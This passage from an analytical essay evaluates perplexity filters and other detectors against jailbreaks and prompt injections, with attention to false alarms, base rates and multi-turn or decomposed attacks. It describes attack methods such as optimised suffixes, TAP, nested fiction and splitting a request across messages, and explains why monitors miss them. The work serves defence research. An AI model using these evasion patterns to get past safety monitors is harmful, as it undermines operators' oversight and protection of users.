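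These rates probably come from very few attack e-mails. The 68.75 per cent rate is exactly 11 out of 16, and the two results for the 20-token window fit 17 and 19 out of 21. With 11 detections in 16, the true rate could be from about 44 to 86 per cent. With zero detections in 16, it could still be as high as 19 per cent.

A later test on Gemini 2.0 used calendar invitations instead of e-mails, again with a 1 per cent false positive rate. The table gives the success rate (%) of the most effective version of each attack.

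| Attack | No filter | Filter | Filter, attack developed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6 | 97.8 | 68.0 |
| Actor Critic | 96.8 | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| TAP | 100 | 99.8 | 62.4 |

The filter barely lowered the success rate of Beam Search, the attack it was supposed to stop. This is consistent with a 75 per cent detection rate, because the table shows only the best version that gets past the filter. If an attacker prepares 16 versions and the filter catches 12, one of the other four may still work almost every time. The drop for Actor Critic suggests that the filter caught some of its strongest versions, although it had caught none on Gemini 1.5.

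Beam Search and TAP did worse when the researchers developed them with the filter in place. The researchers suspect that the filter gave the search programs poor feedback. If so, the filter would not make the system safer against attacks developed elsewhere.

They also warn that one threshold and window size may not suit every topic, because some text, such as code, is naturally improbable. The 1 per cent rate holds for e-mails like those used to set the threshold, so someone whose inbox is full of error logs could see far more false alarms.

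### The cost of running the check

According to the Gemini paper, a provider might be able to run the filter without extra computation. A chat model computes next-token probabilities at every position as it reads a prompt, though it uses only the last set to begin its reply. The provider can keep the probabilities of the prompt's actual tokens and average their surprisals.

An operator without access to those probabilities has to run a separate reference model. NVIDIA timed its GPT-2-large checks on ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens. In the faster of two set-ups, the checks averaged 0.115 seconds on a GPU and 2.06 seconds on a CPU.

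A filter can catch garbled text without using a language model. *Broken-Token* proposes measuring the average number of characters per token. Encoded text contains few common strings, so a tokeniser splits it into many short pieces. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters each. After a simple cipher replaces each letter with another, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters each. For this tokeniser, the filter flags text that averages fewer than 2.92 characters per token.

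The researchers applied five encodings, such as reversed text and Base64, to about 20,000 English prompts. With four tokenisers, the filter separated encoded prompts from the originals with 99.7 to 99.9 per cent accuracy overall. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens. Perplexity from three small language models did not clearly separate the two groups.

The paper gives no false positive rate, but one can be estimated from its accuracy figures. For each tokeniser, four of the five encodings have identical accuracy, which would happen if nearly all the errors were false positives on the same original prompts. In that case, the false positive rate would be about 0.4 to 1.2 per cent, depending on the tokeniser, and below the 1 per cent Google chose for three of the four. The check also takes almost no computation.

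The method has trouble with Chinese and Arabic because ordinary text in those languages also has few characters per token. To recognise such scripts, the researchers add GPT-2's tokeniser, which often splits one Chinese character into several tokens. When decoded separately, each of those tokens produces at least one meaningless symbol, so the decoded pieces together are longer than the original text. This does not happen with English or encoded English.

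A readable jailbreak has a normal number of characters per token, so this filter would miss it. A rare name can still cause a false alarm if the filter scores short windows. For example, if GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a nine-character name into four tokens and the next token has five characters, that five-token window averages 2.8 characters per token, just below the threshold.

### Who gets the false alarms

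False alarms affect some users more than others because many causes of high perplexity recur across a person's prompts. These include a novelist's invented names, a specialist's rare terms and a programmer's symbols. The reference model may also have seen little text in the user's language, and a misspelling such as "definately" turns a common word into a rarer string.

Suppose 95 per cent of honest messages come from users whose false positive rate is 0.2 per cent, and the other 5 per cent come from users whose rate is 16.2 per cent. The overall rate would then be 1 per cent. If a user in the smaller group sends 20 messages a day, the filter would flag about three of them, while most users would rarely notice the filter.

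No perplexity study, from Alon and Kamfonas to the 2026 audit, reports separate false positive rates for these groups. The closest evidence follows.

| Kind of text | Evidence about perplexity filters |
|---|---|
| Fiction | No false positive rate |
| Specialist questions | No false positive rate |
| Program code | NVIDIA expects significantly more false alarms but gives no rate |
| Languages other than English | The same warning from NVIDIA; Boreiko and colleagues' English word-pair filter rejected many plain requests in German, French and Finnish |
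| Misspelled text | Alon and Kamfonas found misspellings among the high-scoring honest prompts but gave no rate |

Even honest text of one broad type can vary widely in perplexity. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B to score documents that a system might retrieve to answer a question. For one set of questions, 495 unaltered documents had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1. For another set, the mean was 13.3. A standard deviation more than three times the mean suggests a few extreme scores. If 1 per cent of the documents scored about 1,000 and the rest about 19, the mean and standard deviation would be close to the first set's.

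Not every kind of detector raises false alarms on code. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes one that tracks signs of harmful intent through the layers of a chat model. In tests on four chat models, it raised no false alarms on a set of coding tasks or a set of school mathematics problems. Its false positive rate was 2.9 to 6.1 per cent on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, so its false alarms affected different users from those of a perplexity filter. But Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that input filters on several platforms often misclassified requests to review code. It suggests the filters mistook harmless keywords or formats for those of an attack.

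### Harmless questions on the same topics

A fair test of a perplexity filter on rare knowledge has to compare harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject. Suppose harmful questions about rare plants typically have a perplexity of 60, botanists' questions about the same plants 58, and small talk 20. A filter with a threshold between 20 and 60 would appear to detect harm if the harmful questions were compared only with small talk, but it would mostly be detecting the plants' names.

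Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, merged five existing datasets, removed requests with similar meanings, and kept 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request for help building a bomb is paired with a question about how bomb technology has changed over recent decades.

They tested six filters, none of which uses perplexity. The results below are for plain requests, before any jailbreak technique.

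| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3, asked to judge the prompt | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard, a small classifier that Meta released for detecting attacks, flagged every prompt, including the harmless controls. Without those controls, it would have looked like the best of the six filters. Llama Guard separated the pairs well, so the wording of most harmful requests is enough to distinguish them from harmless ones on the same topic.

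Prompts about physical harm accounted for 14.3 per cent of the false alarms, privacy for 12.2 per cent and sexual content for 11.4 per cent. Xin and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to words that are alarming out of context, as in a request for a poem about the Holocaust. But if the percentages pool all six filters, PromptGuard produced about 70 per cent of the false alarms, and the ranking would largely reflect how many prompts each category contains.

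Llama Guard also flagged 87 to 90 per cent of nested-fiction prompts, depending on the chat model under attack. Perplexity filters had failed to stop this attack in the two 2024 tests. Llama Guard flagged 58 to 66 per cent of prompts from an attack that divides a request into parts within one prompt. A classifier can therefore detect fictional framing from a prompt's content even if the prompt's perplexity is ordinary.

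A researcher could use the same 417 pairs to test perplexity directly by checking which prompt in each pair has the higher perplexity. If perplexity were unrelated to harm, the harmful prompt would score higher in about half the pairs. A share below 45% or above 55% would be unlikely to occur by chance.

Some pairs would need editing first, because perplexity depends on more than the topic. In one published pair, the harmful prompt is nearly twice as long as the harmless one, and only the harmless one contains people's names. These pairs are plain requests, so a test of fictional framing would also need stories in both the harmful and harmless prompts.

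### How many flags are right

As in the example of rare terms, most flags can be wrong when attacks are a small share of traffic. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of which are attacks. A filter with a detection rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent flags 200 attacks and 9,990 legitimate messages. Only 200 of its 10,190 flags, or about 2 per cent, are correct.

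The next table applies other rates to the same traffic. The third row uses the estimate for hand-written jailbreaks (AUC 0.53), and the last three use rates NVIDIA reports for its own detectors.

| Filter | Detection rate | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 20% | 1% | 200 | 9,990 | 2.0% |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
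| Perplexity, hand-written jailbreaks | 1.3% | 1% | 13 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| NVIDIA's check for long, fluent text | 31.19% | 7.44% | 312 | 74,326 | 0.4% |
| NVIDIA's check for suffixes | 98% | 0.04% | 980 | 400 | 71% |
| NVIDIA's trained classifier | 95.65% | 0.42% | 957 | 4,196 | 19% |

With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, ten of every eleven flags would be false even with perfect detection. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.02 per cent, or one legitimate message in 5,000, for half the flags to be correct.

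The suffix check does much better because its false positive rate is so low, but its figures apply only if every attack contains an optimised suffix. The trained classifier, which NVIDIA evaluated on the JailbreakHub collection, is not a perplexity filter. The figures in both rows also depend on the published rates holding for this service's users.

For hand-written jailbreaks, 13 true flags among 10,003 is hardly better than picking messages at random, which would find 10.

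### What a false alarm costs the user

The harm from those 9,990 false flags depends on what the system does next. Refusal harms users most, because they get no answer and may not know how to fix the prompt. A novelist can remove a swear word if a filter blocks it, but probably wouldn't guess that the names of three invented towns pushed the perplexity over the threshold. Refusing to summarise an e-mail does less harm, because the user can still read it.

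A user whose prompt is rewritten still gets an answer, but the rewriting may change the question. In the Gemini 1.5 tests, paraphrasing the e-mails cut the success rates of Beam Search and Actor Critic to 1 per cent or less, without measurably reducing the quality of summaries. TAP, which produces readable text, still succeeded 36 to 40 per cent of the time. On Gemini 2.0 with paraphrasing, Beam Search succeeded 18 per cent of the time, Actor Critic 53 per cent and TAP 77 per cent, although the researchers had not designed those attacks to get past paraphrasing.

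Rewriting a prompt can still allow a good summary, because a summary keeps only the main points. The Gemini paper warns that complicated or detailed prompts may suffer more. If a novelist's chapter were paraphrased before editing, the comments would be about sentences the novelist never wrote, and a paraphrased program may no longer run. Rewriting would therefore do the most harm to the users whom a perplexity filter flags most often. It also adds a delay, since the chat model can't start until the new text is ready.

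If a second classifier clears the prompt, an honest user loses only a little time. Xin and colleagues measured an average of 0.028 seconds per sample for Llama Guard and 7.22 seconds for o3, which also cost about one US cent per sample. These times cover checking both the prompt and the chat model's reply. The paper's text gives them in milliseconds, but its table uses seconds, the only plausible unit for o3.

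If Llama Guard checked the 10,190 flagged messages in the example and performed as it did on plain requests, it would keep the flag on 192 of the 200 attack messages (96 per cent) and 599 of the 9,990 honest ones (6 per cent). About 24 per cent of the remaining flags would be right, up from 2 per cent. Checking all the flagged messages would take less than five minutes of computing time.

The other 800 attack messages would never reach Llama Guard. Running it on all million messages would take about eight hours of computing time and, at the same rates, catch 960 attack messages instead of 192. It would also flag 59,940 honest messages, though probably fewer in practice, since the 6 per cent rate comes from prompts on sensitive topics. Using perplexity to choose which messages a fast classifier checks saves some computation but misses most of the attacks. The saving is larger with o3, which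 would cost about $98 to run on the flagged messages and $9,600 on the whole million.

The second classifier also has to suit the task. In Google's e-mail test, a classifier built to detect unsafe content flagged 31.1 per cent of harmless e-mails on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1 per cent on Flash. The researchers think the spam in their harmless set resembled material the classifier had learned to reject. Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro itself to look for hidden instructions worked better, with detection rates of 98.7 to 100 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

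Google's most effective classifier checked whether the model's proposed action fitted the user's request, without examining the e-mail or invitation. With this defence in place, no attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded more than 3 per cent of the time, even when the researchers developed the attack to defeat it. A classifier cannot make the same comparison for a jailbreak, because the person making the request is the attacker.

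Human review can correct mistakes that both programs make, but it is slow and exposes private text. At one minute each, the 10,190 flags would take 170 hours to review, and the 791 left after Llama Guard would take about 13. If the system withholds its answer during the review, a user whose prompt was flagged by mistake could wait hours. Answering straight away avoids the delay, but a stranger may still read an unpublished chapter or a question about an illness.

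## Filtering the messages of a multi-turn attack

An attacker can spread a request over a conversation so that each message seems harmless, ambiguous or incomplete. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), which studies a different kind of detector, assumes such an attacker. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites a test in which people using several messages succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that stopped over 90 per cent of single-message attacks.

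A perplexity filter can flag a multi-turn attack at any message, but it has just as many chances to flag an honest user by mistake. Its scores also depend on how much of the conversation the reference model reads.

### Three ways to score a conversation

A filter can score each message alone, score each message given the conversation history, or score the whole transcript as a single text. In the second case, the reference model processes the earlier messages first, but only the new message's tokens count towards the average. The perplexity formula is the same in all three cases.

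As an example with invented figures, suppose a historian asks five questions about Cynewulf of Wessex, each with eight ordinary tokens and a four-token name. When the model reads a question alone, the ordinary tokens average 3.5 nats and the name adds 24 in total. When it reads a later question together with the earlier ones, which already contain the name and the subject, the ordinary tokens average 3.0 nats and the name adds only 4 in total.

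| Text scored | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five questions, alone | 4.33 | 76 |
| First question, given the history (none yet) | 4.33 | 76 |
| Each later question, given the history | 2.33 | 10 |
| All five questions as one transcript | 2.73 | 15 |
| The same transcript with the chatbot's replies | 1.13 | 3 |

The last row assumes five replies of 150 tokens each, with an average surprisal of 1.0 nat because chat models tend to write predictable text. With a threshold of 50, the filter would flag all five questions if it scored each one alone, but only the first if it scored them given the history. It would flag neither version of the transcript.

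Conversation history also makes the next message in a running story less surprising. "Orlo climbs the stairs and lights the lamp" is an odd opening message, but it is ordinary if the user introduced Orlo as a lighthouse keeper two messages earlier. In experiments on single texts, Mao and colleagues showed the same effect with story premises, and Oh and colleagues showed it with rare words.

Giving the filter the conversation history also prevents some false alarms on short messages. For example, "And in winter?" is strange by itself but natural after a question about what gulls eat.

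A change of subject can make a message more surprising to the model, so a question about tides may have higher surprisal after four messages about sourdough than it would alone. A filter could look for messages whose surprisal is higher with the history than without it, but honest people change the subject often, and an attack that builds on the chatbot's replies may never change it abruptly.

Scoring the whole transcript dilutes an odd message, just as scoring a whole prompt dilutes an odd passage. The transcript's average surprisal is the average of the history-based scores, weighted by message length, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the historian's sixth message were twelve tokens of gibberish averaging 8 nats per token, the perplexity of the transcript with replies would rise only from 3.1 to 3.4.

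### How flags add up

If a filter has a 10 per cent chance of flagging each of five sub-queries, and the flags are independent, the chance that all five pass is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The filter therefore flags at least one sub-query in 41 per cent of attacks. False alarms add up in the same way. At a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent per message, the filter flags 4.9 per cent of harmless conversations with ten messages and 18 per cent of those with forty.

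Detection and false positive rates are comparable only if both are measured per message or both per conversation. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a detector for attacks split across several requests, counts an attack as caught if the detector flags at least one of its parts, but counts false positives per request. By these measures, a program that flagged 10 per cent of all requests at random would catch 41 per cent of five-part attacks with a false positive rate of 10 per cent. It would look better than chance even though it would also flag 41 per cent of honest five-message conversations. Counting false positives per request does suit *TwinGate*'s setting, in which the operator can't trace requests to a user.

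Flags within a conversation are rarely independent, because the messages come from one person and usually concern one subject. If messages have an average 10 per cent chance of being flagged, the share of five-message attacks with at least one flag can range from 10 per cent, if the filter flags all five messages of some attacks and none of the others, to 50 per cent, if it never flags more than one message per attack. The historian's questions are close to the lower extreme when each is scored alone, because the same name raises every score.

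False alarms also cluster, since a programmer who pastes code into one message will probably do so again. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of messages in 98 per cent of conversations and 20 per cent of messages in the other 2 per cent. The overall rate is still about 0.5 per cent. Over ten messages, the filter would flag about 2.8 per cent of all conversations, compared with 4.9 per cent if every conversation had the same rate, but it would flag 89 per cent of the conversations in the smaller group.

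A simulation of a different defence shows that single-message results can badly underestimate false alarms in conversations. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, describes a layered system for government chatbots that blocks a user only when several signs agree. In the simulation, the system blocked none of 570 harmless single queries but 21 of 150 harmless conversations, or 14 per cent. Calculating the conversation rate from the single-query rate would have predicted no blocked conversations. Each conversation had three to ten messages, and 40 per cent of the conversations included security-related vocabulary.

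### What happens after a flag

An attack can succeed even after the filter blocks one of its messages, because the attacker can still get answers to the other sub-queries if the conversation stays open. Suppose any three of five answers are enough, and the filter independently blocks each sub-query with a probability of 10 per cent. The attack then succeeds 99.1 per cent of the time, although the filter blocks at least one sub-query in 41 per cent of attacks. If the attacker needs all five answers and the operator ends the conversation at the first blocked sub-query, the success rate falls to 59 per cent.

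A flag can also come too late. With the same probabilities, 16 per cent of the detected attacks get their first flag at the fifth sub-query, after the chatbot has answered four. *THRD* (2026), a defence that judges the conversation as a whole, evaluates each reply only after the chatbot has sent it and uses the result at the next message, on the grounds that one partly helpful answer rarely completes the harm. This delay is less safe if the chatbot can run code or call outside services. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* points out that a single response can then start an irreversible action before any check on the reply.

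A false alarm does more harm if it ends the conversation, so an operator might require two flags first. If flags were independent, this would cut detection from 41 to 8 per cent of five-message attacks, and false alarms from 4.9 to 0.11 per cent of honest ten-message conversations. But if false alarms cluster as in the example above, about 1.25 per cent of honest conversations would still get two flags, eleven times the estimate based on independence. Nearly all of these would belong to the small group whose ordinary messages score high.

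### The missing test

A literature search found no test of a perplexity filter on multi-turn or decomposed attacks. It also found no study that attributes a filter's success in blocking sub-queries to fictional stories or rare knowledge.

Two papers on attacks come close to testing perplexity filters on the messages of a multi-turn attack. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that repeated patterns in long single prompts lowered the perplexity of the whole prompt but slightly raised the windowed score. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) tested decomposed attacks against several other defences but left out perplexity filtering because the researchers could not see the target models' token probabilities. They could have computed perplexity with a separate reference model instead.

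A direct test would have to separate the effect of the story from that of the rare name. Researchers could write each sub-query in four versions, with and without a story and with a rare or a common name. If a filter flagged "What do gulls eat on Tesh?" but passed "What do gulls eat on Malta?", the difference would be due to the name. Researchers would also need to run the filter on benign conversations of similar length about the same subjects and report false positives per conversation.

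The test should leave out the original, unsplit request, as *TwinGate*'s does, because a chatbot under a decomposed attack never receives it. It should also compare all three scoring methods. If a rare name causes most of the flags, scoring each message alone should catch more sub-queries than scoring it given the history, but also raise more false alarms on honest conversations about the same name.

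### Four-message attacks in the 2026 audit

*Breaking the Assumptions* tested its perplexity filter only on single prompts. A separate part of the audit ran four-message attacks on the same six chat models, in 1,000 conversations per model. The defence was a monitor that adds up evidence over the conversation.

After each message, a scorer rates how harmful it seems. The monitor converts the rating into an increment, ℓ, which is positive if such a rating is more common among harmful messages and negative if it is more common among harmless ones. It then updates a running total:

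G after message i = max(0, G after message i − 1 + ℓ for message i)

An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening does not offset later evidence. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and use it to detect changes in a series of measurements.

The attacks succeeded in 2,526 of the 6,000 conversations (42.10 per cent). The table compares the models, with all figures in percentages.

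| Chat model | Single prompts that succeed, no defence | Four-message attacks that succeed, with the monitor | Four-message conversations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 0 | 75.7 | 12.7 |
| Granite 4.1, 30B | 56 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 24 | 56.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6, 35B | 0 | 34.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | 0 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 refused every single-message attack but was the most vulnerable model to four-message attacks, so a model's resistance to single messages doesn't reliably predict its resistance in a conversation. The audit did not run the four-message attacks without the monitor, so the results can't show whether the monitor lowered the success rate.

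The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the successful jailbreaks, or 12.11 per cent. It also raised one in 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, or 15.1 per cent. These appear to be failed attacks, although the audit counts them as false positives. An operator looking for malicious users would want to know about them, and if an alarm ended the conversation, the monitor may have caused some of the attacks to fail. The 15.1 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise an alarm on honest users.

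Half of the conversations used a scorer that looks for keywords and half used a language model as the scorer. The pooled results could hide a large difference between the two, so the audit recommends reporting each scorer's results separately as the most important next step. The monitor's designers had reported a success rate of 93 per cent on another collection of decomposed attacks, which the audit attributes to the individual messages in that collection being more suspicious.

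Such a monitor could compute its increments from perplexity, most simply by subtracting a baseline from each message's average surprisal. For the historian's five questions, suppose the baseline is 3.8 nats for messages scored alone and 2.8 for messages scored given the earlier conversation.

| Question | Running total, scored alone | Running total, given the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
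| 2 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 0 |

With a threshold of 2, scoring each question on its own would trigger an alarm at the fourth question, because the monitor counts the same rare name again each time. Scoring each question given the conversation history would not trigger an alarm. An attack that repeated one rare name would produce the same totals, so the monitor could not distinguish it from the historian's questions.

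Adding up evidence across messages can help only if harmful and harmless messages have different distributions of perplexity. If the distributions are the same, each score is equally common in both groups. An increment based on the two distributions is then zero for every message, and the total stays at zero however long the conversation lasts. The hand-written jailbreaks that Chen and colleagues tested came close to this case, with an AUC near 0.5, although they were single prompts.

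### Rewarding persistence instead of averaging

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) also combines scores across a conversation, but with a formula simple enough for a program that sits between the user and the chatbot and cannot call a language model. The program searches each message for phrases in several categories. For example, an attempt to change the chatbot's role has a weight of 0.5, and a claim that an administrator has given permission has a weight of 0.3. A message's score is the sum of the weights of its matched categories, up to a maximum of 1.

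Averaging these scores doesn't catch an attack whose messages all score below the threshold. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however many messages there are, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Giving later messages more weight doesn't help, because no weighted average can exceed the highest score. The perplexity of a whole transcript has the same limit.

Corll's formula starts from the highest message score and adds to it:

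score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The category term is zero if nothing matches. One bonus adds 0.2 when scores rise over at least three messages in a row, and another adds 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same text. The total can't exceed 1, and the program blocks the conversation at 0.7 or above. Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category give 0.5 + 0.45, or 0.95, so the program blocks the conversation. If only one of four messages has a match, with a score of 0.3, the total is 0.41 and the conversation continues.

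On conversations set aside for testing, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks, or 90.8 per cent. It flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20 per cent. A strength of this test is that 10,000 of the harmless conversations were real exchanges with ChatGPT. The false positive rate was also measured on whole conversations, so an operator does not have to estimate it from single messages.

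The attacks are less realistic, because Corll wrote nine of them and assembled the other 579 from WildJailbreak sentences chosen to fit the categories the program looks for. The results also depend on the fixed weights. The factor of 0.45 had lower values during tuning, and raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted the detection rate from 77.4 to 89.8 per cent, because conversations that matched one 0.3 category in every message then reached exactly 0.7. Real attacks would probably vary more, so the detection rate would change more gradually.

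The formula caught nothing in two other collections where attackers used innocuous wording, one of gradually escalating attacks and one of social engineering. Corll left both out of the main results because phrase matching cannot track the direction of a conversation. The 90.8 per cent figure therefore does not apply to requests split into ordinary questions. The precision of 81.5 per cent also reflects a test set in which more than one conversation in twenty was an attack. If the share were one in 1,000, about 7 per cent of the flags would be correct.

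Perplexity could be an extra category in Corll's formula. The formula counts persistence as a sign of attack, but a specialist may also use rare terms throughout a conversation. Suppose a message with high perplexity gets a weight of 0.3, and a historian asks four consecutive questions about Cynewulf. If the filter scores each message on its own and flags all four, the total is 0.3 + 0.45, or 0.75, and the program blocks the historian. If the filter scores each message together with the conversation history and flags only the first, the total after four questions is 0.41 and the conversation continues.

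Fiction could cause false alarms even sooner. Many of the 121 false positives came from role-play and creative writing, where a phrase such as "you are now in character as" matches the role category, which has a weight of 0.5. If an invented name in the same message added 0.3 for perplexity, the message would score 0.8, and the program would block the conversation before the story began.

The extra category would also remove one of the formula's advantages, its speed. Corll avoids language models because of the delay they add, estimated at 100 to 500 milliseconds for a classifier. NVIDIA's GPT-2-large checks fall within that range on a GPU.

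### Unusual patterns across a conversation

A system can also compare a whole conversation with harmless ones. One layer in Patil's simulation uses six measurements, none of which is perplexity. They include the average and highest similarity to hostile language, how much the subject drifts, and the number of messages. The layer flags a conversation if any measurement is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless conversations.

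This layer flagged 97.5 per cent of attacks that escalated gradually and all of those that changed subject slowly. But another layer, which keeps a running risk score, had already caught every attack of both types. Only 0.1 per cent of the 716 attack scenarios, or about one, were caught by this layer alone, so it added almost nothing to the system's overall detection rate. Its possible contribution was small anyway, because only 90 of the scenarios were multi-message attacks.

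Patil generated those 90 conversations for the simulation, which may have made them easier to detect. On single requests, the combined system caught 70 per cent of Patil's imitations of one public benchmark but only 47 per cent of the benchmark's real prompts. The perfect result on gradual attacks needs a similar check against independently written conversations.

False alarms can accumulate across measurements as well as across messages. If the six measurements were independent and followed bell curves, about 12.9 per cent of harmless conversations would exceed at least one limit. The layer flagged 10.7 per cent of the 150 harmless conversations, which Patil had also used to set the limits. The measurements are correlated, since a conversation with a high average similarity to hostile language usually has a high maximum too.

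Perplexity could serve as a seventh measurement, for instance as the average surprisal of the user's messages given the history. Under the same assumptions, adding it would raise the expected false positive rate from 12.9 to 14.9 per cent. The simulation could not show any benefit on gradual attacks, because the system already caught all of them. The measurement might help detect optimised suffixes, but catching those does not require a conversation-level detector.

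Patil argues that defences based on different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. With assumed bypass rates of 30, 15, 20 and 5 per cent, four independent layers would let through only 0.045 per cent of attacks. In Patil's table, this rises to 3.5 per cent when failures are moderately correlated and 8.2 per cent when they are highly correlated, although the paper's formula gives about 1.2 and 4.3 per cent. A perplexity filter and a classifier of meaning use different evidence, but a calm, fluent question can pass both because nothing in its wording is unusual or hostile.

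### Detectors that read the history

Reading the whole conversation does not guarantee better detection. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for GPT-4o against five multi-turn attacks, using 159 harmful goals. In these attacks, a program has another model grade each reply and uses the grade to revise its next message. The table gives the attacks' average success rate.

| Defence | What it examines | Attacks that succeed |
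|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3% |
| LlamaGuard | Each exchange separately | 48.1% |
| WildGuard | Each exchange separately | 46.1% |
| QwenGuard | Each exchange separately | 40.4% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | The conversation so far | 54.2% |
| Neural Barrier Function | The conversation so far | 50.2% |
| D-Judge | Rewrites the chatbot's replies | 8.6% |

All three single-turn classifiers did better than both history-aware detectors. The detectors also differ in their models and training, so the comparison doesn't show that reading the history made detection worse. Testing that would require running the same detector with and without the earlier messages. The comparison has no false positive rates and no perplexity filter.

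A detector may gain more from reading the chatbot's planned answer than from reading old messages. *Cognitive Firewall* describes TurnGate, a trained monitor that reads the history and the candidate reply and blocks at the earliest turn that would enable harm. A question about a rare compound can have the same perplexity whether the answer is a history of its discovery or instructions for misuse, but a monitor that reads the reply can distinguish the two. Perplexity could be another input, but it would be useful only if it helped the monitor predict harm better than it could from the text alone.

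To learn that, a monitor needs examples of harmless conversations that resemble attacks. *TRACE* (2026), a defence that weighs an innocent and a hostile explanation of the user's messages, trains on multi-turn attacks based on 300 harmful behaviours, along with ordinary conversations and safe conversations on sensitive subjects. A monitor that uses perplexity scores should train on safe conversations in which novelists return to the same invented town and chemists repeat the same rare term. Otherwise it could learn to treat their vocabulary as a sign of attack.

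D-Judge rewrites the chatbot's replies so that they keep their meaning but mislead the model that grades them for the attacker. This is why it cut the success rate so sharply, but Gong and colleagues expect it to fail against attacks prepared in advance on another model. D-Judge does not try to detect attacks. Perplexity could select which conversations it rewrites, which would reduce the extra computing time but not improve the rewriting.

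As with paraphrasing, that choice would mean worse answers for the users whom the filter flags, including novelists. In a test of ordinary tasks, D-Judge lowered GPT-4's average score from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. Writing scores fell the most, from 9.65 to 8.25, and role-play scores fell from 8.90 to 8.20. Gong and colleagues think the real loss may be smaller, because a language model graded the answers and D-Judge is designed to influence such grades.
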